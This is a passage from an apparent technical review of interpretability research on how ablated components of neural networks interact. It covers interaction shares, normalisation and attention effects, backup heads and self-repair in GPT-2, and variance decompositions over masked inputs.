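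The ablation method itself adds some interaction. Butler and colleagues zeroed the ablated heads and multiplied the output of the remaining heads in the same layer, by 2 if half were on and by 4 if a quarter were on. A head's contribution therefore depends on how many other heads in the layer are on. For a layer of 32 heads whose effects would otherwise add exactly, this scaling alone produces an interaction share of about 3% at p = ½. It would do so at every depth, so it does not explain the rise with depth.

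A pruning test checked whether the interactions were useful. The task was to choose which heads to keep, given a limit on their number, so that accuracy stayed as high as possible. Butler and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

- ProxySPEX, with an optimiser that searched for the best set according to its single effects and interactions
- LASSO, an additive regression, keeping the heads with the best individual contributions
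- the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size

The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy on the 111 held-out questions at every size tested. Interactions learned from one set of questions therefore helped on another, which would be unlikely if they were only noise. But the test compares a few carefully chosen masks, so it does not measure how much of the variance over random masks comes from interactions.

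### Every subset of five heads

An experimenter can test every combination of ablated heads if the set of heads is small enough. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this while testing claims that particular heads perform particular roles. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short questions about arithmetic, numbers, dates and times. For each model and type of question, Quirke searched for heads whose ablation damaged performance on that type more than on the others, and kept the top five. Quirke then zeroed each of the 31 non-empty subsets of those five heads and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

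Together with the intact network, these runs form a complete table of 32 masks, enough to calculate the interaction share exactly. Quirke tabulates the drop for each head alone and for all five together but not the additive residuals for the subsets. We can still compare the joint drop with the sum of the single ones:

| Model and questions | Sum of the five single drops | Drop with all five off | Ratio |
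|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | 0.95 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.90 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, properties of numbers | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.85 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0.631 | 0.545 | 0.86 |
| Mistral, properties of numbers | 0.718 | 0.543 | 0.76 |

The joint drop is smaller than the sum in all six rows, which is the pattern of an AND. Gong and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the name-writing heads and their backups.

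The way Quirke chose the heads probably explains some of this difference. Each head was in the top five because ablating it alone did damage. This search would tend to miss redundant heads, because ablating one of them alone does little damage.

These ratios are not interaction shares, and the last row shows how far apart the two can be. Adding up the single drops overstates the joint drop by 0.175, or 32%. Suppose interactions between pairs cause the whole discrepancy. If all ten pairs contribute equally, the interaction share of the five heads at p = ½ is only about 1%. If one pair causes all of it, the share is about 10%. (It could be higher still if some interactions have opposite signs and cancel in the joint drop.)

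The two measures differ so much because they use different masks. Summing the drops from ablating each head alone extrapolates from the intact network to the mask with every head off, so the errors from all ten pairs accumulate. The share uses the best-fitting contributions and averages over all masks, most of which have two or three heads off. An additive account can therefore be accurate on typical masks and still be a third too high for the mask that ablates the whole group.

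### Filters and weight rows

Shah and colleagues (2024) ran the largest tests of additivity, by number of parts. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits an additive model to random masks for one input at a time. Every mask zeroes the same fraction of the parts. They then tested the additive model's predictions on new masks.

In image classifiers, the parts were usually filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. In language models, they were rows of the weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. The score was the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. For GPT-2, the score was this margin averaged over all the tokens of a short story.

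| Network | Parts | Ablated at a time | Fitting masks | Average correlation | One minus its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 rows | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

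The last column gives an upper limit on the share of variance due to interactions. If an additive prediction has a correlation of r with the score, scaling and shifting it to fit as well as possible leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. The adjusted prediction is still additive, so the best additive model leaves at most that fraction unexplained.

The true figure could be lower because the fitted contributions contain errors. The fit for the ImageNet classifier used fewer than five masks per coefficient. Averaging the correlations over many images before squaring also raises the limit, since the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

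The earlier rule for fitting error gives a share of about 0.43 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose limit was 0.45, and about 0.47 for the ImageNet classifier, whose limit was 0.58. Using a fifth as many masks on the CIFAR-10 classifier lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, which is consistent with a small fitting error. By this estimate, having too few masks cannot account for most of what the additive models miss in these two networks.

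With this many parts, turning off even 5% is a severe ablation, because 1,136 filters go off at once. This may explain why the share exceeds 40% with 90% or 95% of the parts on, even though it shrinks as the retention probability approaches 1. When Shah and colleagues tested the GPT-2 contributions on other ablation sizes, the average correlation rose to 0.89 with 1% of the rows off and fell to 0.83 with 5% off. For Phi-2, turning off 1% instead of 2.5% did not raise the correlation.

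The share also depends on the score. The margin can be non-additive even if every logit is additive, because the highest wrong answer can change from one mask to another. GPT-2's score is averaged over a whole story, which may explain part of its better fit, because interactions on different tokens can cancel.

Later work has extended the task set by COAR beyond single contributions. Butler and colleagues present their study of heads as an instance of that task with interactions added. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, fit a small, smooth network to the responses of a larger one and calculate pairwise and three-way interactions from the small network's second and third derivatives. They applied this method to classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. But they perturbed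 the classifier's input particles rather than its internal parts, so their results do not measure interactions between parts.

### The values side by side

| Parts | Ablation and fraction kept | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 SAE features, one late layer (Ma and colleagues) | Removed, half kept | Logit or logit difference, per prompt | Share of 1.5% to 8.2% |
| 16 SAE features, layer 8 or 9 (Ma and colleagues) | Removed, half kept | Logit or logit difference, per prompt | Share of 11% to 32% |
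| 16 steering directions, one per layer (Ma and colleagues) | Added, half used | Accuracy on 1,400 questions | Share of about 64% |
| Heads in vision–language models (Kim and colleagues) | Image information replaced, a quarter kept | Rescaled logit | Share below 23% on average |
| 96 heads in three layers (Butler and colleagues) | Zeroed and rescaled, half kept | Accuracy on 120 questions | Interactions grow with depth |
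| Five selected heads (Quirke) | Zeroed, every subset | Log-probability of the answer | Joint drop 0.76 to 0.95 times the sum |
| Filters in image classifiers (Shah and colleagues) | Zeroed, 90% or 95% kept | Margin over the best wrong answer | At most 45% and 58% |
| Weight rows in language models (Shah and colleagues) | Zeroed, 97.5% kept | Margin over the best wrong answer | At most 28% and 56% |

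These values cannot be averaged into one figure for a network, because each is a fraction of a different variance. The 4% for a typical behaviour at a late layer is a fraction of the variance in a logit difference as the set of features present at one token changes. The 64% is a fraction of the variance in exam accuracy as the set of directions present across 16 layers changes.

The ablations also differ in strength, even when they have the same name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing, mean ablation and resampling as different doses of one intervention and points out that the dose depends on the prompt or the donor. Backup heads that respond to the ablation further distort the measured effects. In several rows, the experimenters picked parts for being active or important, so those parts are not a random sample of the network.

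Comparisons within one design, such as Ma and colleagues' comparison of early and late layers, are safer because the ablation and the score stay the same.

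## Why effects fail to add: normalisation, attention and backup parts

An interaction share measures the size of interactions but does not identify their cause. To find the cause, an experimenter can repeat the ablations while freezing one later step at its value in the intact network. The step might be a normalisation factor, an attention pattern or the output of a particular head. If the interaction shrinks, some of it was passing through that step. When several steps contribute, their separate amounts may not add up to the whole interaction, because the steps can interact too.

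### Normalisation

A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before the unembedding, and usually before each attention layer and MLP. Ablating one part changes this length, which rescales every other part's contribution.

In a simplified example, the stream has only two numbers. The answer's logit is 10 times the first number divided by the length of the vector. Parts A and B each add 3 to the first number, and the rest of the network sets the second number to 8.

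| Parts on | Stream | Length | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (6, 8) | 10 | 6.00 |
| One of them | (3, 8) | 8.54 | 3.51 |
| Neither | (0, 8) | 8 | 0 |

A directly contributes 3 to the intact logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 2.49, because removing A shortens the stream and so raises B's contribution from 3 to 3.51. The drops from ablating A and B separately add up to 4.98, while ablating both together lowers the logit by 6. The interaction share at p = ½ is about 1.4%.

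Normalisation can also make a neutral part look harmful. Suppose a part C supplies 3.5 of the 8 in the second number. Ablating C reduces the stream's length to 7.5 and raises the logit to 8, even though C writes nothing in the direction of the answer. When A and B are both off, ablating C doesn't change the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this effect when nothing but normalisation follows the ablated head:

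change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. In the example, S/S′ is 1.17, and the formula gives 0.17 × 6 − 1.17 × 3, or −2.49. S/S′ − 1 multiplies the whole logit, so a small change in length can matter. If the logit is 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The normalisation factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, on 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They suggest that heads that promote the same next token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector.

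Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, the tendency of other parts to make up for an ablated one. Two later studies attribute less to it. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors in GPT-2 small, the backup heads in the naming task kept 81% of the growth in their effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked in larger models to normalisation. These figures are not directly comparable, because Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a head's lost contribution came back from any source, while the later studies followed particular parts that compensate.

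### Attention

An attention head gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values at those positions. Lowering one score therefore raises the weight on every other position.

Suppose a head can attend to three positions. Two hold the right name and have a value of 1, and the third has a value of 0. Part A gives one name position a score of 3, part B gives the other name position a score of 3, and all other scores are 0. The head's output is 0.976 with both parts on, 0.955 with one off, and 0.667 with both off, which is close to an OR of the two parts. Ablating either part alone lowers the output by 0.021, but ablating both lowers it by 0.309, about seven times the sum of the two separate drops.

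*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives exactly how a head's output a responds to a small change in its input uⱼ at an earlier position j:

∂a/∂uⱼ = pⱼW_V + pⱼ(vⱼ − a)kᵀ

Here pⱼ is the weight on position j, vⱼ is its value, W_V is the matrix that computes values, and k describes how the position's score depends on the input. The term pⱼW_V is the effect of changing the value. The term with vⱼ − a is the effect of shifting attention, and it vanishes when vⱼ equals a, the average the head is already producing. Shifting attention between two positions that carry the same name does not change the head's output.

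This can also make gradient-based estimates of an ablation's effect inaccurate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient for an attention score can be close to zero even when the output is very sensitive to the attention weight itself. In the example, a gradient would make both A and B look unimportant.

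The formula is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting its size. *Cross-Layer Interaction* turns it into an upper bound. The bound held at all 12 sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it was typically 71 times the measured value.

### MLPs and parts in sequence

An MLP applies a non-linear function to the sum of what earlier parts have written, which is how the toy model produced AND, OR and XOR. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) works out the consequences for a head and the MLP in the same layer. Khemais ablates a part by editing its weights so that it can no longer write in chosen directions. For a single part, this gives the same result as replacing its output.

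Let r be the stream after the attention step, η the head's contribution to it, and g the combined effect of normalisation and the MLP. Ablating the head changes the MLP's output by

Δ = g(r − η) − g(r)

A prediction that freezes the MLP's output misses this change. Ablating only the MLP causes no such error, because the head comes before the MLP and the MLP's input stays the same. For a small η, Δ is approximately the slope of g at r multiplied by −η. The error in that approximation is at most Λ‖η‖², where Λ is a bound on the curvature of g.

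Δ is the error of a frozen prediction, and it does not always match the interaction between two parts. Its effect on the score equals the interaction between the head and the MLP if we zero the whole MLP and the score depends linearly on the stream after this layer. Ablating the head then removes η and changes the MLP's output by Δ, ablating the MLP removes g(r), and ablating both removes η and g(r). The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops, is therefore the effect of Δ on the score.

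Parts in sequence can therefore interact even if the network is linear. In the earlier example of erasure, an early part adds 3 to a logit and a later part subtracts whatever the early part added. The score is 3 if the early part is on and the later part is off, and 0 otherwise. This is an AND with one switch reversed, so its interaction share at p = ½ is 1/3. The two parts interact because the later part's switch opens and closes a route by which the early part affects the score. Heads in the same layer do not feed into each other, so they interact only through later non-linear steps.

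Khemais also measured the error of frozen predictions for 39 combinations of ablated parts in five small transformers trained on a lookup task. The larger the error in the score, the less often the additive account predicted the edited network's answer (a rank correlation of −0.83). Some correlation is to be expected, since both measures compare the same prediction with the same network. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a threshold between good and bad predictions, but it did not hold across all 39.

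### Interactions between layers

When the ablated parts are in several layers, *Cross-Layer Interaction* splits the error of the frozen prediction exactly into the sum of the errors from ablating each layer's parts separately, plus a cross-layer remainder. For two layers, the remainder, R, is the pairwise interaction between the two groups of parts. It also equals a double integral of a second derivative, which measures how weakening one group changes the effect of weakening the other.

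Across 1,440 measurements in the same small transformers, the sum of the single-layer errors had a median size of 0.31 logits, and the cross-layer remainder had a median size of 0.59. The two often cancelled, so the median total was only 0.30. In one extreme case, with a head ablated in each of two neighbouring layers, the median was 3.85 logits for the single-layer errors and 0.11 for the total. An additive prediction can therefore be accurate even when there are strong interactions.

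For the three head-MLP pairs mentioned earlier, measured on naming prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, R was 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the two single effects. The paper found no general rule for predicting the sign of R.

### Backup heads in the naming task

Self-repair is easiest to study in GPT-2 small's naming task. Wang and colleagues identified three name-mover heads that copy the name to the output, and eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are turned off. Gong and colleagues ablated these groups separately and together. In the intact network, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's.

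| Heads ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The interaction between the name movers and their backups appears only when both groups are switched off. If an experimenter tested either group alone, its parts would seem to act almost additively and barely matter. A set of parts can therefore look additive when the experiment leaves out its backups.

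If we treat the name movers as one part and the backups as another, the four margins are 2.57, 2.29, 2.27 and 1.27, and the interaction share at p = ½ is about 13%. With all 11 heads off, about half of the margin remains, so other parts must also support the behaviour.

Direct logit attribution shows where the compensation comes from:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | With name movers off |
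|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Some of this is explained by copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are promoting. When the name movers are off, these heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

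To check that the backups' response protects the behaviour, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Conditional co-ablation

Searching for backups by testing every combination of heads would take too many runs. Conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues propose, starts from a set S of parts already known to matter, here the three name movers. For each candidate part u:

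1. Ablate u in the intact network and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate S, then ablate u as well, and record how the logits change from those with only S ablated.
3. Measure the size of each change, and subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 2.

A high score means that u matters more once S is gone. The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's token probabilities, so it doesn't require the right answer. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 284 evaluations of the network on a set of prompts.

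Their first proposition explains why step 1 is not enough. They construct a network whose logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here q is 1 when the main parts are on and 0 when they are off, b is a backup part's activation, and w is a fixed change to the logits. Another part, n, has the same activation as the backup but no effect on the output. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so the backup has the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero) as n. When q = 0, the bracket equals b and the backup supplies all of w. No score based on those three measurements in the intact network can distinguish the backup from n.

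The proof covers scores that measure one part at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups from relations between parts in the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers found the documented backups nearly as well as conditional co-ablation did. But ablating the heads chosen this way, together with the name movers, reproduced the effect of ablating the documented backups less closely than conditional co-ablation's choices did.

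Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect that activation patching assigns to one part includes interaction terms that depend on the states of other parts. In the naming circuit, these terms hide some parts that matter only under certain conditions and exaggerate the importance of others.

The second proposition of Gong and colleagues states what the extra ablations measure:

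(effect of u with S off) − (effect of u with S on) = Σ I(R ∪ {u})

The sum runs over every non-empty subset R of S, and I is the Möbius term measured from the intact network. This follows because the effect of u with S off is the joint effect of ablating S and u minus the joint effect of ablating S. Each joint effect is the sum of the Möbius terms for all subsets of the ablated parts. Every term without u appears in both sums and cancels, leaving the effect of u alone plus all its interactions with members of S.

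For three name movers, the right-hand side contains three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. Two extra ablations give the total of these terms but not their individual values. This total cannot replace the interaction share, because terms can cancel in it and it describes the removal of only one set.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

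| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best intact-network attribution method | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Pairwise interactions with the name movers only | 0.927 |
| Ranking by similar activity in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Pairwise interactions alone do almost as well as the full method, which suggests that higher-order terms add little to this ranking. The result also depends on which heads are removed, since the probability fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

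A probability of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Only four of those ranked in the top eight. Outside this task, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the experimenter to know which main parts to remove.

### A cell-biology model with the opposite pattern

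Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested three-way ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three SAE features from layers 0, 5 and 11, with seven of the groups from a single biological pathway. He ablated every combination within each group in 200 cells and measured the effect on features in layer 17.

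Ablating three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases, about the same effect in 5.8% and a larger effect in 0.14%. On average, the joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for two features and 0.59 times for three.

A joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects is the pattern of an AND, which for three features would give a ratio of 1/3. Redundant features, such as the name movers and their backups, have a joint effect larger than the sum. The near absence of such effects here is therefore evidence against backups among these features, although Kendiukhov interprets the results as massive redundancy with no synergy.

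The same pattern could arise if the features act in sequence. If a feature in layer 0 acts partly through the features in layers 5 and 11, adding up the effects of ablating each one separately counts some of the same damage more than once. Overlapping biological information is a less convincing explanation, because the one group that combined two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the others.

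The way the effects are measured also makes ratios below 1 more likely. Kendiukhov added up absolute effect sizes, so when two effects in opposite directions cancel, their combined effect falls below the sum. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the values, and it may not add even when the average changes add. Because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position, a feature that one ablation has already pushed out of that group cannot fall any further.

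### Is redundancy part of normal operation?

A backup might contribute only after the main part is ablated, or its contribution might always depend on the main part. Complete ablation can't distinguish these cases because it compares only two states. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead changes the main part gradually and checks whether the backup switches on suddenly or responds steadily.

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons' signal with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and −1 is that opposite value. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer:

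contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. A negative γ means that the part contributes more to the right answer as the main signal weakens. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. If a backup switched on only after the main signal had failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

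The term γλ is a pairwise interaction, because the effect of switching off the later part depends on the dose given to the main one. On this account, self-repair requires no new process when an ablation occurs. Some later parts with negative slopes oppose the right answer in the intact network and do so less when the main signal weakens.

The results for GPT-2 small support the same conclusion. In the naming task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues also scaled down the name movers in four equal steps. The average loss from ablating one backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups were already active in the intact network, where they contributed 0.57 to the margin.

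Rushing and Nanda, however, found that self-repair varied greatly from token to token in ordinary text and sometimes more than made up for the loss. The straight-line rule also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the 81 parts were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

Doses between −1 and 1 cover values that real statements produce, so the parts depend on each other in normal use. But an ordinary naming prompt does not turn off all three name movers at once, and the evidence that the backups can then take over completely and preserve most of the margin comes only from ablation.

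## Results when inputs are varied instead of parts

An experimenter can also leave every part of a network on and change the input, for example by masking words in a prompt or covering regions of an image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes scoring inputs, training examples and parts as the same problem. The variance decomposition therefore also works for inputs if the experimenter varies them independently. But the interaction share then measures how the inputs combine, which can differ completely from how the parts combine.

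### Additive inputs with interacting parts, and the reverse

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two parts, A and B, which output 0 when ablated.

In a chain, A adds the two inputs and B copies A's result to the output. The intact network computes x₁ + x₂, so the inputs don't interact. With switches m_A and m_B on the parts, the output is m_A·m_B·(x₁ + x₂), which is an AND of the two parts on any input except (0, 0).

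Consider a network with two parts side by side, where A outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B outputs −2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network's output is their sum. With both parts on, the network computes the XOR of its inputs, but on any given input, each part adds the same amount to the output whether or not the other part is on.

| Network | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share over inputs | Output on input 11 with both parts, only A, only B, neither | Share over parts at p = ½ |
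|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| Side by side | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 0 |

A chain of ten such parts would have an interaction share of about 0.99 when the parts are varied, but its output would still be additive in the inputs.

Inputs can interact inside a single part, because one part can apply a non-linear function to several inputs. Two parts interact only if the effect of one depends on whether the other is on. The share of behaviour that depends on interactions between inputs is therefore not evidence for or against the accuracy of a part-by-part account.

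### Regions of an image

Sobol indices were first applied to neural networks by varying the inputs. In *Look at the Variance!* (2021), Fel, Cadène and colleagues divided an image into an 11 × 11 grid, dimmed each of the 121 regions by a random amount, and used Jansen's formulas to estimate first-order and total indices for the predicted class's score. With 32 masks in each of the two starting lists, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image.

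Comparing the two indices shows which regions matter only in combination. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered to the classifier only if an eye was visible.

To test the indices, Fel and colleagues replaced pixels with grey in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower result means that the ranking found the important pixels sooner. These are averages over 2,000 photographs:

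| Classifier | Ranked by first-order index | Ranked by total index |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.170 | 0.121 |
| VGG16 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| EfficientNet | 0.129 | 0.104 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

The total index did better than the first-order index in all four classifiers, which suggests that interactions between regions matter. Some of the gap may be noise, because first-order estimates were less precise than total-index estimates in tests by Puy and colleagues, and 32 samples are few for ranking 121 regions.

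On film reviews, Fel and colleagues found that removing one word at a time ranked words better than total indices did (0.531 against 0.662 for the language model BERT, where lower is better). The masks for the total indices removed half of the words on average, often including the ones that decided the sentiment. When the masks removed only about one word in twenty, the total indices' score improved to 0.527. The retention probability therefore matters for inputs as well as for parts.

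### Masked text

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, with an additive LASSO regression on four kinds of input:

| Task | What the switches control | Number of switches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Words | 256–512 | Logit of "positive" |
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | Sentences | 64–128 | Perplexity of the original answer |
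| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | Words | 256–512 | Perplexity of the original answer |
| Matching images to captions (MS-COCO) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | Contrastive loss |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model, and the contrastive loss measures how poorly an image and its caption match relative to other pairs.

Both methods learned from the same random masks and then predicted the scores of 1,000 new masks per example. Butler and colleagues measured the fraction of variance that the predictions explained. On average across the tasks, this fraction was about 15% to 25% higher for ProxySPEX than for the additive model.

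That gain is relative to what the additive model explains, so it differs from the share of variance due to interactions. For example, if an additive model explained 70% of the variance, a 20% improvement would raise this to 84%, so interactions would account for at least about 14% of the variance.

The additive model also stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. We would expect this if interactions were the main obstacle. At the largest setting, the additive model had 16,384 masks to fit 257 coefficients for a 256-word review. By the earlier rule, fitting error with that many masks would inflate the residual by less than 2%, so nearly all the remaining error would come from interactions.

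The interactions also helped Butler and colleagues choose which inputs to remove. Removing the inputs they selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those they selected with the additive model.

### Ten slots with two options each

The inputs combined more simply in an experiment in *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026). The model had to choose between the numbers 5 and 7, given a prompt that contained a list of ten animals. Each slot in the list had two possible animals, picked at random, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts. The score was the log-odds of answering 5, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of 5 to the probability of 7.

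Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran all 1,024 prompts for each of 16 sets of animals and averaged the results. In Qwen2.5-7B, single effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance, and adding pairs raised the total to 96.8%. The interaction share was therefore 12.7%, and about three quarters of it came from pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, single effects and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. Lists of 12 and 14 animals gave a similar pattern in both models.

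### Why some inputs interact more than others

The results for animals and for masked text are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different scores and very different numbers of switches. Masking half the words of a review, which leaves broken text, is also a more severe change than swapping one animal for another in a list, which still leaves a normal list. Milder ablations of parts tend to give smaller interaction shares, and the same reasoning applies to changes in the input.

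The structure of language probably contributes to these interactions too. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. The interactions shrank steadily as the two tokens got further apart and as the pair got further from the token to be predicted.

Interaction was often stronger between words of the same idiom, such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from its separate words. In BERT this held at all distances between the words, while in GPT-2 it appeared mainly at larger distances. BERT also showed stronger interactions between words with close grammatical connections, even when Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs at the same distance. Animals in a list have few such connections, so their effects are plausibly closer to additive.

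Like SPEX, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats most possible interactions between inputs as negligible. But a few interactions can account for a large share of the variance, and in XOR a single one does.

### Decomposing activations instead of scores

Varying the inputs also lets an experimenter decompose the network's internal activations. The same averages define the terms, but because an activation is a vector, the average squared length of each term replaces its variance.

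The effect of one factor alone can dominate such a decomposition. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) studied language models writing the same 20 programs in several programming languages. What the program computed explained more of the variation in the middle layers than the language did.

Interactions can also grow as a network processes its input. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separated word representations into an effect of the word's class, an effect of the individual item, and their interaction. The interaction measured 0.0009 to 0.0088 at layer 0 and 0.0455 to 0.2449 in deeper layers.

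This is the opposite of the usual trend for SAE features, whose interactions depend on the non-linear steps after their layer. Interactions between inputs depend on the steps before the layer, and deeper layers have more of these steps.

### A task whose answer is an interaction

These results don't show whether a network uses the interactions in its activations. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* by removing the interactions one at a time.

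In their main task, the prompt says that an event lasts from one month to another, and that this is the same length of time as from a third month to a month the model has to supply. If the three given months are January, March and May, the answer is July. Calling the given months A, B and C and counting in a circle of 12, the answer is

D = C + (B − A)

The experiment covered all 12³ = 1,728 combinations of months, each with ten variations in the name, the type of event and the date. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the right month first in 62.2% of prompts with three different months, and in its top three in 85.4%. Guessing would put it in the top three 25% of the time.

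Arora and colleagues split the activation at the last token into its mean and seven other terms:

activation = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The difference B − A and D are both pure interactions, like XOR. If we fix either A or B and average over the other, every difference is equally likely, so information about B − A can only appear in the term h_AB. Knowing any two of the months leaves all 12 answers equally likely, so information about D can only appear in h_ABC.

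In Llama's middle layers, h_AB depended mainly on the difference B − A. Its share of the activation's variation peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17–18. Around those same layers, the share of h_ABC rose sharply and its value began to depend on the answer.

### Removing one interaction at a time

To test whether the model used a term, Arora and colleagues subtracted it from the last token's activation at one layer and let the rest of the network run normally. In a second test, they kept only that term and the mean. These are the effects on top-three accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B:

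| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| h_AB | Largest loss at layers 15–17 | Accuracy preserved until about layer 17 |
| h_ABC | Sharp loss from about layer 18 | Accuracy above that of the unmodified model after layer 17 |
| h_BC and h_CA | Little change at any layer | Sharp loss from about layer 15 |

Removing h_AB at an early layer did little damage, probably because later attention heads could still read the months from earlier tokens.

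The terms h_BC and h_CA also depended strongly on the differences between their months, but the model barely used them. Control prompts suggest that a clear pattern like this can arise in an activation simply because related words occur together. When the prompt mentioned three months but the answer required no comparison between them, the pairwise terms were small but still reflected the differences, and the three-way term stayed close to zero.

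Removing h_AB at layer 15 also prevented the normal rise of h_ABC at layer 18. This suggests that the model first computes the difference between A and B and then uses it to produce the answer.

Changing the terms changed the answer predictably. At layers 15–17, replacing the average h_AB vector for one difference with the vector for a difference four months larger moved the prediction towards a month four months later. From layer 18, changing h_ABC in the same way had this effect instead. Replacing the h_AB vectors for months with those from a version of the task about hours recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing the originals.

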